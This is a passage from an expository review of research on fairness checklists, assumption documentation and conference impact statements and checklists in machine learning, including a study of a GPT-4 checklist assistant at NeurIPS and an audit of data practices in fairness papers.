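Adapting the checklist took substantial work. Participants wanted to add rules specific to their field, such as American law on patient records, and to regroup items or skip whole stages. They then had to turn each item into a task that someone could finish. One participant loved the prompt about who would gain or lose power, but predicted that colleagues would reply, "Well, what do I do about that?" At the bank, the prompt might become an instruction to interview the loan officers whose judgement the classifier replaces. That would be useful, but unlike the original prompt, it would not cover the applicants.

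Customisation can also remove an item a team needs. Madaio and colleagues describe a case from earlier research in which a team adapted a documentation template for one dataset and then reused it for another that seemed similar. The adapted template lacked sections that turned out to be highly relevant to the second dataset. The team had assumed the two datasets raised the same questions, and the adapted template made that assumption harder to notice.

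Participants nevertheless saw benefits in adapting the checklist together. The practitioner who had used the other ethics checklist described going through it with the team at the start of a project. If someone later asked why the model included race or gender, the team could point to that conversation and explain that they needed the information to measure differences between groups. A consultant thought the completed form mattered less than the awareness people developed after filling it in a few times.

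These reports of usefulness are plausible, but the researchers relied on what participants remembered or imagined. They did not watch teams at work or compare projects that used a checklist with projects that didn't. The researchers had also designed the tool they were asking about, which may have made some participants more polite.

Nearly all participants were unsure who should be in charge. They generally expected product managers to adapt the checklist, but didn't know who would judge whether an item was complete or who could stop a project that failed one. The product manager who had used the checklist wanted an adviser with the training and authority to tell a team it had overlooked something. The practitioner who had used the other list warned that if a compliance officer simply required the form, people would "just do it as busywork". That practitioner thought such a list was useful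 for people who discuss ethics in good faith, but didn't know how to get a company to have such discussions.

### An assumption and its target

Checklists and datasheets depend on people's ability to recognise their own assumptions. Ramaravind Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners for *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* to find out what they understand by "assumption". Most participants were engineers, data scientists or managers. They discussed their own projects and then analysed short extracts from the documentation of three large language models. The study covers machine learning in general, so fairness was only one of the subjects that came up.

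Mothilal and colleagues borrow their account of assumptions from informal logic, the branch of philosophy that studies arguments in everyday language. On this account, an assumption is a premise that someone uses to support a target, which can be a conclusion, a goal or a decision. For example, if someone leaves a variable out of a model, their target may be to keep the model simple, and their assumption may be that the variable is unnecessary.

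It is hard to assess a premise without knowing the target. Suppose the bank's data scientist writes, "One year of repayment records is enough." A colleague can't tell whether this is reasonable without knowing what the records are for. If the target is to estimate how many borrowers will miss a payment next year, one year may be plenty. If it is to identify everyone who would eventually repay, the premise leaves out people who fall behind at first and later catch up.

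Practitioners thought about assumptions in two ways. Some treated them as independent objects outside the technical work. They started projects from these assumptions and rarely examined them or said what they were for. One developer's most basic assumption was that numbers can model human behaviour, because without it "there's no work". Practitioners with this view often turned an assumption into a requirement that an expert or another team had approved, or into a limitation that they mentioned at the end of a report.

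Other practitioners defined assumptions relative to a particular part of the work, such as the quality of the data, the design of a model or a business goal. This makes an assumption easier to identify and check. But the team then needs to take a step that depends on the assumption, so it is under pressure to find reasons to keep it. One scientist admitted that the team assumed its data were correct because it didn't have time to check everything.

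Whichever view they took, many practitioners looked for assumptions only after something surprised them. A technical lead described taking certain things for granted until a model performed suspiciously well, and then the team would check whether the training data had accidentally contained the answer. This is a sensible way to catch technical faults but poorly suited to finding unfair ones. If the bank's managers already expect Group B to repay less often, a model that predicts this will not surprise them.

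### Why records seldom give reasons

Some of the practitioners' companies already kept lists of assumptions, in dedicated trackers or in ordinary project-management software. These lists usually contained a brief description and the name of the person responsible, but seldom explained why the team had made the assumption or what depended on it. The interviews point to several causes:

- Documents and trackers gave people no guidance on how to record an assumption, so most simply listed it.
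- People shortened what they wrote. A technical lead would rewrite an assumption several times until it was a clear, simple statement, and later "would forget what I had in mind".
- Different people wrote and used the records. A lead data scientist went straight to a language model's technical documents and treated the accompanying safety reports as "terms and conditions".
- One explanation tended to lead to another assumption, and nobody had agreed how much detail was enough.

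Teams also rarely updated a record after acting on it, so a reader might not be able to tell whether a listed assumption still held.

As a remedy, Mothilal and colleagues propose writing the target beside each assumption and stating how the two are connected. An assumption may be about what the target means, whether the chosen action is appropriate, or how that action will achieve the target. The table applies this to a bank whose target is to treat applicants from both groups fairly and whose chosen action is to equalise error rates among people who would repay.

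| What the assumption concerns | The bank's assumption |
|---|---|
| The meaning of the target | Fair treatment is a matter of how the bank treats people who would repay |
| Whether the action is appropriate | Equalising these error rates is better than leaving the classifier alone |
| How the action achieves the target | Equal error rates in the bank's records will mean equal error rates among real applicants |

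The three entries could be wrong for different reasons. A philosopher might dispute the first, a manager the second and a statistician the third. If the bank had written only "we assume that equal opportunity is appropriate", all three might have objected without realising that their objections differed.

Mothilal and colleagues illustrate the format with a report on PaLM 2, one of Google's language models. One question was whether the company had given priority to particular groups when choosing the people who labelled its data, and the report's answer was "No." The researchers reconstruct several assumptions behind that answer, including that hiring stays inclusive if no group gets priority. Their example shows that the format can bring out a hidden premise when researchers apply it with care. It doesn't show whether a team with a deadline would fill in three rows for every assumption,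 and the bank could easily have dozens of assumptions.

### How far practice has changed

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026) is the broadest review of company practice so far. It covers 161 studies of industry practitioners, published between 2019 and August 2025, on responsible AI, which includes privacy, transparency and safety as well as fairness.

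Adoption has grown. In the earlier studies, many practitioners had never used a fairness toolkit, and some had not heard of one. Since 2023, more practitioners have reported using toolkits, written guidelines and documentation in their daily work, and some companies have created specialist jobs and regular fairness tests. Most of this evidence comes from different people in different studies, so part of the apparent growth could come from changes in whom researchers interviewed. One study avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They believed that the industry had begun to treat AI ethics as more important.

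There is much less evidence on fairness checklists in particular. Deng and colleagues see a notable shift between earlier findings, in which such checklists rarely became part of daily work, and the 2024 study, in which they say practitioners "actively customized checklist items". But ten of the 13 people in that study had never used the checklist, and most of the customising took place in an interview. The study shows that practitioners can adapt a fairness checklist when a researcher asks them to, which is weak evidence that companies have started using such checklists.

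Time and support have not kept pace with adoption. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners described understaffed teams and schedules that left room only for superficial tests. In regulated fields such as finance and recruitment, some organisations had made fairness testing a formal requirement without assigning anyone who knew how to do it. (The number of papers shows how often researchers heard the complaint, not how many companies have the problem.)

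Deng and colleagues warn that these conditions can produce "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up procedures that satisfy a regulator but don't change its decisions. They cite Edelman's research on American employers, who created new personnel procedures after anti-discrimination law was passed. Courts came to accept these procedures as evidence of diligence even where little else had changed. If regulators treated fairness checklists the same way, a completed form would give the bank some legal protection whether or not anyone had thought about the answers.

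The methods used in the 161 studies explain why so little is known about changed decisions. Interviews were used in 106 papers, surveys in 28 and workshops in 26. Three papers used contextual inquiry, in which researchers question people about their work as they do it, and only two used controlled experiments. An interviewer can find out whether someone has used a checklist and what they thought of it, but that person usually can't know what the team would have decided without it, and may prefer to believe the effort was worthwhile.

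All of the reviewers had published studies that qualified for the review, most work at Microsoft, and two helped to develop the fairness checklist. Their involvement in the field probably made them better at finding relevant papers. But an outsider might have been more sceptical about the signs of progress, although the reviewers are frank about how much has not improved.

### When fairness competes with a deadline

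*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, December 2025) is a useful check on the impression of steady progress. It draws on interviews with 26 people about AI projects in 23 countries. The invitations asked for experience with AI and did not mention fairness, so the study was more likely than the checklist studies to reach people with no special interest in fairness.

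Some of the practitioners interviewed knew little about fairness. One said, "first time I hear about fairness", and another thought that "if accuracy is greater than 80%, then the model is fair". Most understood more than this by the end of the interview, but the interviewers had explained fairness to those who were unfamiliar with it, so some of the later answers may make practitioners look better informed than they were.

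Boufaied and colleagues found that teams often gave fairness a lower priority than model performance, delivery dates and missing features. Practices varied widely. At one data science manager's company, planning templates made fairness a topic in regular team meetings, and staff recorded decisions in the same software as their other tasks. But ten of the 26 participants reported that their organisation did not officially document fairness requirements. One said that everything happened through internal meetings. Without written records, a team might be unable to trace an assumption that someone voiced a few months earlier.

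Twelve participants defined fairness largely in terms of data, for example as having balanced and accurate records. A practitioner with that view could answer a checklist's item on datasets thoroughly and treat its item on fairness criteria as a repetition. At the bank, such a person might work hard to include enough borrowers from Group B but never ask whether treating them fairly requires equal error rates.

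These interviews are compatible with the review's finding that adoption has grown. Some companies now have specialists and regular tests, while many teams elsewhere still have neither. Neither source can show how common each situation is. Boufaied and colleagues recruited volunteers through LinkedIn and personal contacts, and their participants, who included several AI researchers, averaged about four and a half years' experience. The studies in the review drew mainly on practitioners in the United States and Europe.

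### Lessons from aviation and surgery

Other professions have used checklists for much longer. Commercial pilots already relied on them in the 1980s, when a series of airline crashes involving misused checklists led researchers to examine how crews worked. As Madaio and colleagues recount, aircraft manufacturers had often written the lists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. The listed actions were simple and well understood, but crews skipped items that seemed redundant or ran several together, and so missed critical ones. The researchers recommended fitting the list to each airline's routines and having one pilot read out every item while the other confirmed it.

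*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality in a global population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reported fewer deaths after hospitals began using a checklist in the operating theatre. But after the Canadian province of Ontario required its hospitals to use surgical checklists, Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant change in deaths.

One explanation is that a checklist works when staff have training and support, and stops working when it becomes another compulsory form. There is some support for this in a review of surgical checklists by Borchard and colleagues, cited by Madaio and colleagues, which found that staff used checklists more, and with better results, when they had helped design and introduce them. But the contrast between the two studies cannot establish this explanation by itself. The hospitals in the earlier study may have had more room to improve, or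 other changes in care may have affected the results. A finding of no significant change also does not rule out a small benefit.

The comparison does justify caution about early successes. If a few enthusiastic teams at the bank reported good results from a fairness checklist, the bank could not assume that it would help every team once it became compulsory. The bank would also learn little from a high completion rate, because teams can complete a form without changing how they work.

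The bank cannot infer from the surgical studies whether a fairness checklist would work in the first place. A hospital can count deaths, and everyone agrees that fewer are better. If the bank's team reduced the gap in wrongful refusals but increased the gap in approval rates, people would disagree about whether lending had become fairer. Many items on a surgical checklist also confirm a known step, such as checking the patient's identity, whereas two competent people can carefully consider whether an assumption is well justified and reach different answers.

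Madaio and colleagues consider structural engineering a better model. Engineers use checklists to make sure the right people have met and discussed a project's risks, many of which nobody could have listed in advance. There is little research on whether these checklists work, perhaps because construction projects take so long and are rarely repeated in the same form.

Surgery may still be a useful precedent for the conversations that a checklist starts. After hospitals introduced surgical checklists, nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns, and surgeons were more likely to listen. This is close to what practitioners hoped for when they asked for a big red button. But a nurse in an operating theatre knows who is performing the surgery, whereas several practitioners in the 2024 study could not say who in their company had the authority to stop a launch.

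## Do conference checklists and impact statements change research?

A conference can stop a piece of work, while several practitioners could not find anyone in their companies to do so. Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which review full papers, so a new rule at a large conference affects thousands of authors at once. Cooper and other critics addressed their proposals to researchers, and conference rules are the closest thing to a large trial of those proposals. Most of the evidence concerns machine-learning researchers in general, with the main exception being an audit of 142 fairness papers.

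### The broader impact statement

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a broader impact statement covering ethical aspects and possible good and bad consequences for society. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers submitting very theoretical work could write that it did not apply. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that the instructions conflicted. According to one page, reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but the call for papers allowed rejection on ethical grounds.

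Writing an impact statement can help an author notice assumptions, though the statement itself is not a list of them. For example, a researcher who has to explain how a lending classifier might harm people may notice that its training data include only borrowers the bank approved.

Nanayakkara and colleagues read a random sample of 300 impact statements from about 1,900 accepted papers and grouped their contents by theme. A statement could cover several themes.

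| Theme | Statements (of 300) |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 90 (30%) |
| Bias and fairness | 72 (24%) |
| Robustness and reliability | 64 (21%) |
| Privacy | 58 (19%) |
| Environment | 30 (10%) |
| Employment | 19 (6%) |

Authors often treated efficiency as good in itself, without saying who would benefit from it. They used "bias" for both discrimination and statistical error, and in some statements it was impossible to tell which they meant. Mitchell and colleagues' distinction between societal and statistical bias would have helped.

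Some statements did reveal assumptions. One listed as a possible downside that the paper's theoretical guarantees held only if an assumption was correct. Another included advice for practitioners to check how realistic the modelling assumptions were for their application. This is useful, but it leaves the checking to people who may know the method less well than its inventors.

An impact statement could also introduce a new assumption. According to one, decision-makers could use the paper's method to "ensure that all decision models will be fair after the deployment". That claim assumes at least that the method's metric captures fairness and that future cases resemble past ones, but the sentence mentions neither assumption.

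Authors who wanted to avoid discussing their work's impact could copy a sentence from the official instructions: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence." In 27 of the 300 statements, authors wrote that their work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences because it was theoretical. But in another 30, authors whose work was also theoretical described possible effects, such as better tools for preventing leaks of private information, so some of the 27 could probably have done the same.

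Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, analysed all 1,898 statements by computer, with some sorting by hand. The average length was 169 words. The shortest statements consisted of the words "Not applicable", and the longest, in the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, ran to 4,337 words. About 10 per cent of papers effectively opted out. (The researchers found 74 statements ambiguous and counted 45 of them as opting out, so stricter or looser sorting would give anything from 7 to 11 per cent.)

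The opt-out rate was 25 per cent for theory papers and 1 per cent for the 77 papers on social aspects of machine learning, the category most likely to include fairness research. Fairness researchers were therefore probably among the most willing to write an impact statement. They could have done so without examining their own premises, since it is easy to fill a paragraph with the benefits of reducing discrimination.

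Authors generally seem to have emphasized the positive. Synonyms for "positive" appeared an average of 4.6 times per statement, and synonyms for "negative" 3.6 times. Synonyms for "strength" appeared 1.3 times, and synonyms for "limitation" 0.6 times. Ashurst and colleagues call these counts a crude proxy, because an author can describe a benefit or a harm without using any of these words.

The NeurIPS impact statement requirement almost certainly changed what papers contained. Earlier research by Birhane and colleagues (cited by Nanayakkara and colleagues) had found that influential machine-learning papers very rarely discussed benefits or harms to society. There is much less reason to think the requirement changed the research itself, because the statements mostly looked back on completed work and NeurIPS announced the rule when many projects were already well advanced.

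Authors also spent little time on their impact statements. In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to the conference. The great majority had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Sixteen per cent had looked for outside help. Respondents described the statement as a burden, although some supporters said that thinking it through had been the most valuable part.

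### From a statement to a checklist

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after one year. The 2021 organisers said that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility, and introduced a checklist on responsible research. It included a question on whether authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society. This discussion now counted towards the page limit. Each paper got an extra page, but authors could use it for other material.

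The NeurIPS checklist is still compulsory. Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, authors should consider potential harms but need not write a separate section on them. The main natural-language processing conferences, which share a reviewing system called ACL Rolling Review, have a similar checklist.

| | NeurIPS | ACL Rolling Review |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations | Encourages a separate section | Requires a section with that title, outside the page limit |
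| Assumptions in theory | Asks for the full set behind each theoretical result | Has no separate question |
| Assumptions in experiments | Asks authors to state implicit ones | Asks authors to state implicit ones |
| Meaning of "bias" | Does not ask | Asks which definition the paper uses, and why |
| Grounds for rejection without review | The checklist is missing | Authors systematically fail to justify answers or say where the information is |

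Both lists' guidance includes the sentence "empirical results often depend on implicit assumptions, which should be articulated." Under both, authors should also assess how well their results would hold if strong assumptions failed. This is very close to what Cooper recommended. But the examples are statistical, such as the assumption that observations are independent or that data contain no noise. An author could follow this guidance carefully and warn that the experiments used only two datasets, without mentioning the assumption that equal error rates are enough for fairness.

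ACL Rolling Review's question about bias goes further by asking for both a definition and the reason behind it. It applies only to papers that analyse bias in models, which would include many fairness papers about language.

The wording of the NeurIPS guidelines on societal harm has become slightly weaker. NeurIPS (2022) told authors who identified a harm that they "should" discuss ways to reduce it. The current guidelines use "could" instead.

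### Do more complete answers mean better papers?

*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) studied 10,405 completed checklists from four language-processing conferences held in 2020 and 2021. This older checklist covered reproducibility (whether other researchers could repeat the work), not fairness. Its items included a link to the code, the number of training runs and a description of any new data. Authors had to mark each item "yes", "no" or "not applicable", but didn't have to add anything to the paper.

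Papers with more "yes" answers on the checklist were more likely to be accepted. When Magnusson and colleagues grouped papers by their number of "yes" answers, that number accounted for about half of the variation in acceptance rates between the groups (r² = 0.53). Papers with a "yes" for every item were accepted less often than this pattern predicts. The researchers suspect that some of these papers' authors ticked everything without checking, and that reviewers judged the papers rather than the checklist answers.

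Papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often, but this doesn't show that the checklist improved research. Careful teams might answer "yes" to more items and also have more papers accepted, even if they worked in exactly the same way before the checklist existed. In that case, the checklist would record a difference between teams without causing it. Similarly, papers that collected new data had an acceptance rate about 5 percentage points lower than the others, but that doesn't mean researchers should stop collecting data.

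Comparing reporting before and after the checklist gives more direct evidence of its effect. In a 2019 study, Dodge, Smith and three colleagues read 50 papers from a 2018 conference and recorded how many reported each of ten items. After the checklist was introduced, authors said they reported eight of the ten at higher rates. However, this compares what readers found in papers with what authors said was in them. When reviewers at NeurIPS in 2019 checked authors' answers about code, the share of papers with code available fell from 38.8 to 27.7 per cent. If authors at the language conferences overstated by the same proportion, the 46 per cent who said they had linked to their code would fall to about 33 per cent.

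The rates also hardly changed from one year's conference to the next, so any improvement seems to have come when the checklist was introduced. By their authors' own account, 14 per cent of the papers that presented new data still did not describe how it was collected. Readers of those 650 papers would struggle to judge whether the data measured the right thing.

### Checking the answers with a language model

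Volunteers at NeurIPS in 2024 could have a language model review their checklist answers before they submitted their papers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes the assistant, which was based on OpenAI's GPT-4. For each of the 15 questions, it received the paper and the author's answer, looked for mismatches between them, suggested improvements, and marked the answer as satisfactory or in need of work. Only the authors saw the results.

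The assistant could prompt an author to state assumptions. One author answered that the checklist question about theoretical assumptions did not apply because the paper contained no theory. The assistant agreed, but recommended stating the assumptions behind the paper's statistical models. A human reviewer with many papers to read might easily have accepted the author's answer.

The assistant received 234 submissions, including repeat versions of some papers. Of the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after using it, 70 per cent found it useful and 70 per cent planned to make changes, though their expectations beforehand had been higher. Of 52 responses that described problems, 20 described inaccuracy and 14 excessive strictness. The feedback to every author called for improvements to at least 8 of the 15 answers, and in one case it treated a paper's thought experiment as a real experiment.

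What authors changed is more informative than whether they were satisfied. In 35 survey responses, they described specific revisions:

- Fourteen would give fuller justifications for their checklist answers.
- Six would add details about experiments, data or computing.
- Two would correct a wrong answer on the checklist.
- At most two mentioned improving the discussion of limitations, where an implicit assumption would most likely appear.

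Among papers submitted twice, the clearest effect was on the checklist itself. Authors submitted 40 papers a second time, and for 39 of them they had rewritten at least one checklist justification. More than half of the rewritten justifications had at least doubled in length. For 22 papers they had changed an answer, usually only one. Goldberg and colleagues compared the two versions of each checklist but did not measure changes to the papers, so some authors may have revised their research as well.

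The study had no comparison group, its participants had chosen to use the assistant, and authors often revise a paper in the last week before a deadline anyway. Newer models would probably make fewer factual mistakes than GPT-4 did. But the researchers also found that an author could get better marks by having AI rewrite the justifications with invented details, and newer models wouldn't necessarily fix that. The assistant was also unreliable on the question about the conference's code of ethics, where its marks varied about as much between repeated runs on one paper as between different papers.

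### What fairness papers leave out

The most direct evidence about fairness researchers comes from *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024), an audit of 142 papers published between 2014 and June 2021 at fairness workshops and at major conferences on fairness and machine learning. The auditors counted each paper's use of a dataset as one experiment, which gave 280 experiments on 36 datasets. Of these experiments, 262 involved a prediction. The auditors searched each paper, its appendices and any code for the information a reader would need to reconstruct what the researchers had done.

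| Information | Experiments in which it was missing |
|---|---|
| What the model predicted | 41 of 262 (16%) |
| Which characteristics, such as race, the authors treated as protected | 23 of 262 (9%) |
| Which variables the model used | 98 of 262 (37%), and readers would have to guess in another 34 (13%) |
| Source code for the analysis | 172 of 280 (61%) |

Most strikingly, the first row shows that in about one in six experiments, a reader could not tell what the model was predicting, and so could not assess whether the predicted variable was a good proxy.

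Authors who used the same dataset also made very different choices. The COMPAS data sort defendants into six racial categories. Of the 59 papers that gave enough detail about how they handled race, only one kept all six categories, while 38 dropped some groups and 20 merged them. In 53 papers, two groups remained. No method of dropping or merging groups kept Asian or Native American defendants as separate categories. Few papers explained these choices. Anyone who concludes from a two-group version that a method works "across racial groups" assumes that the missing groups don't matter to the result.

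Simson and colleagues tested how much such choices matter, using data on a Portuguese bank's telephone sales calls that nine papers had prepared in seven different ways. They trained 13 models on each of the seven versions, ranked the models by predictive performance and by fairness, and compared the rankings across versions. The average correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, was 0.75 for predictive performance but only 0.04 for fairness, measured by equalized odds. The second-best model for fairness on one version was the second-worst on another.

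Two of the auditors had already found similarly large swings in their multiverse analysis, but that analysis included some options they considered questionable. In the audit, every option came from a published paper. Part of the disagreement is unsurprising, because the protected characteristic was not the same in every paper, and a model that treats age groups alike may not treat married and single customers alike. Rankings by demographic parity were also more stable. Even so, readers can't tell what a fairness result means if the paper only names its dataset.

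The audit also illustrates the value of stating a choice. Ten of the 22 papers that used a popular German credit dataset reported taking each borrower's sex from one of its columns. That column does not contain the necessary information. Because the papers reported this choice, a reader could discover that their results about men and women had no basis. The mistake would have been much harder to find if they had said only that they measured fairness between the sexes.

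These counts cover only information about data. A paper can fully report its target, variables and protected groups without defending its choice of metric. The audit therefore measures undocumented modelling choices but not how many papers leave out normative assumptions.

The audit can't show whether checklists helped, either, because nearly all the papers appeared before NeurIPS introduced its current list. In a follow-up, the auditors looked at fairness papers from two conferences in 2023 and found that eight of the ten most popular datasets were still the same and that none of the experiments examined religion. But they recorded only which datasets and protected characteristics the papers used. They did not count missing information again, so the follow-up can't show whether the amount changed.

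### What a requirement can and cannot do

One argument for compulsory disclosure is that it protects honest authors. Many of the researchers who tried REAL ML feared that admitting limitations would get a paper rejected. If everyone has to discuss limitations, an author who does so no longer stands out. The conferences also tell reviewers not to penalise honesty, although a reviewer who has just read about a serious weakness may struggle to follow that instruction.

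Checklists also inform reviewers. ACL Rolling Review describes its checklist as a list of answers to questions that reviewers would otherwise have to ask. At two of the conferences that Magnusson and colleagues studied, 60 per cent of reviewers called the older checklist somewhat useful and 17 per cent very useful. A reviewer of a fairness paper could use an answer about the definition of bias to start a discussion that the paper had avoided. Newcomers may benefit most, since a student writing a first paper can learn from the checklist what the field expects.

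The strongest objection is that authors normally fill in these forms after they have chosen the data and the metric, as with REAL ML. ACL Rolling Review encourages authors to read its list early for this reason, but neither conference system checks whether they do. Stanford avoids the problem by having researchers answer its questions before they receive funding and begin the research.

Conferences can also enforce the presence of an answer much more easily than its quality. They reject papers that omit the checklist but usually accept stock answers to it. This may be unavoidable with thousands of submissions, because an expert needs time to judge whether an author has found the important assumptions.

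Publishing the answers could help, because later readers have more time than reviewers. NeurIPS now prints the completed checklist with each accepted paper. Magnusson and colleagues reported that ACL, a main language-processing conference, would make its answers public in 2023. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that publication would be required at EMNLP, another such conference, and at the ones that followed. A reader who sees "yes" beside the question about limitations can turn to the section the author names and check whether it covers the choice of metric.
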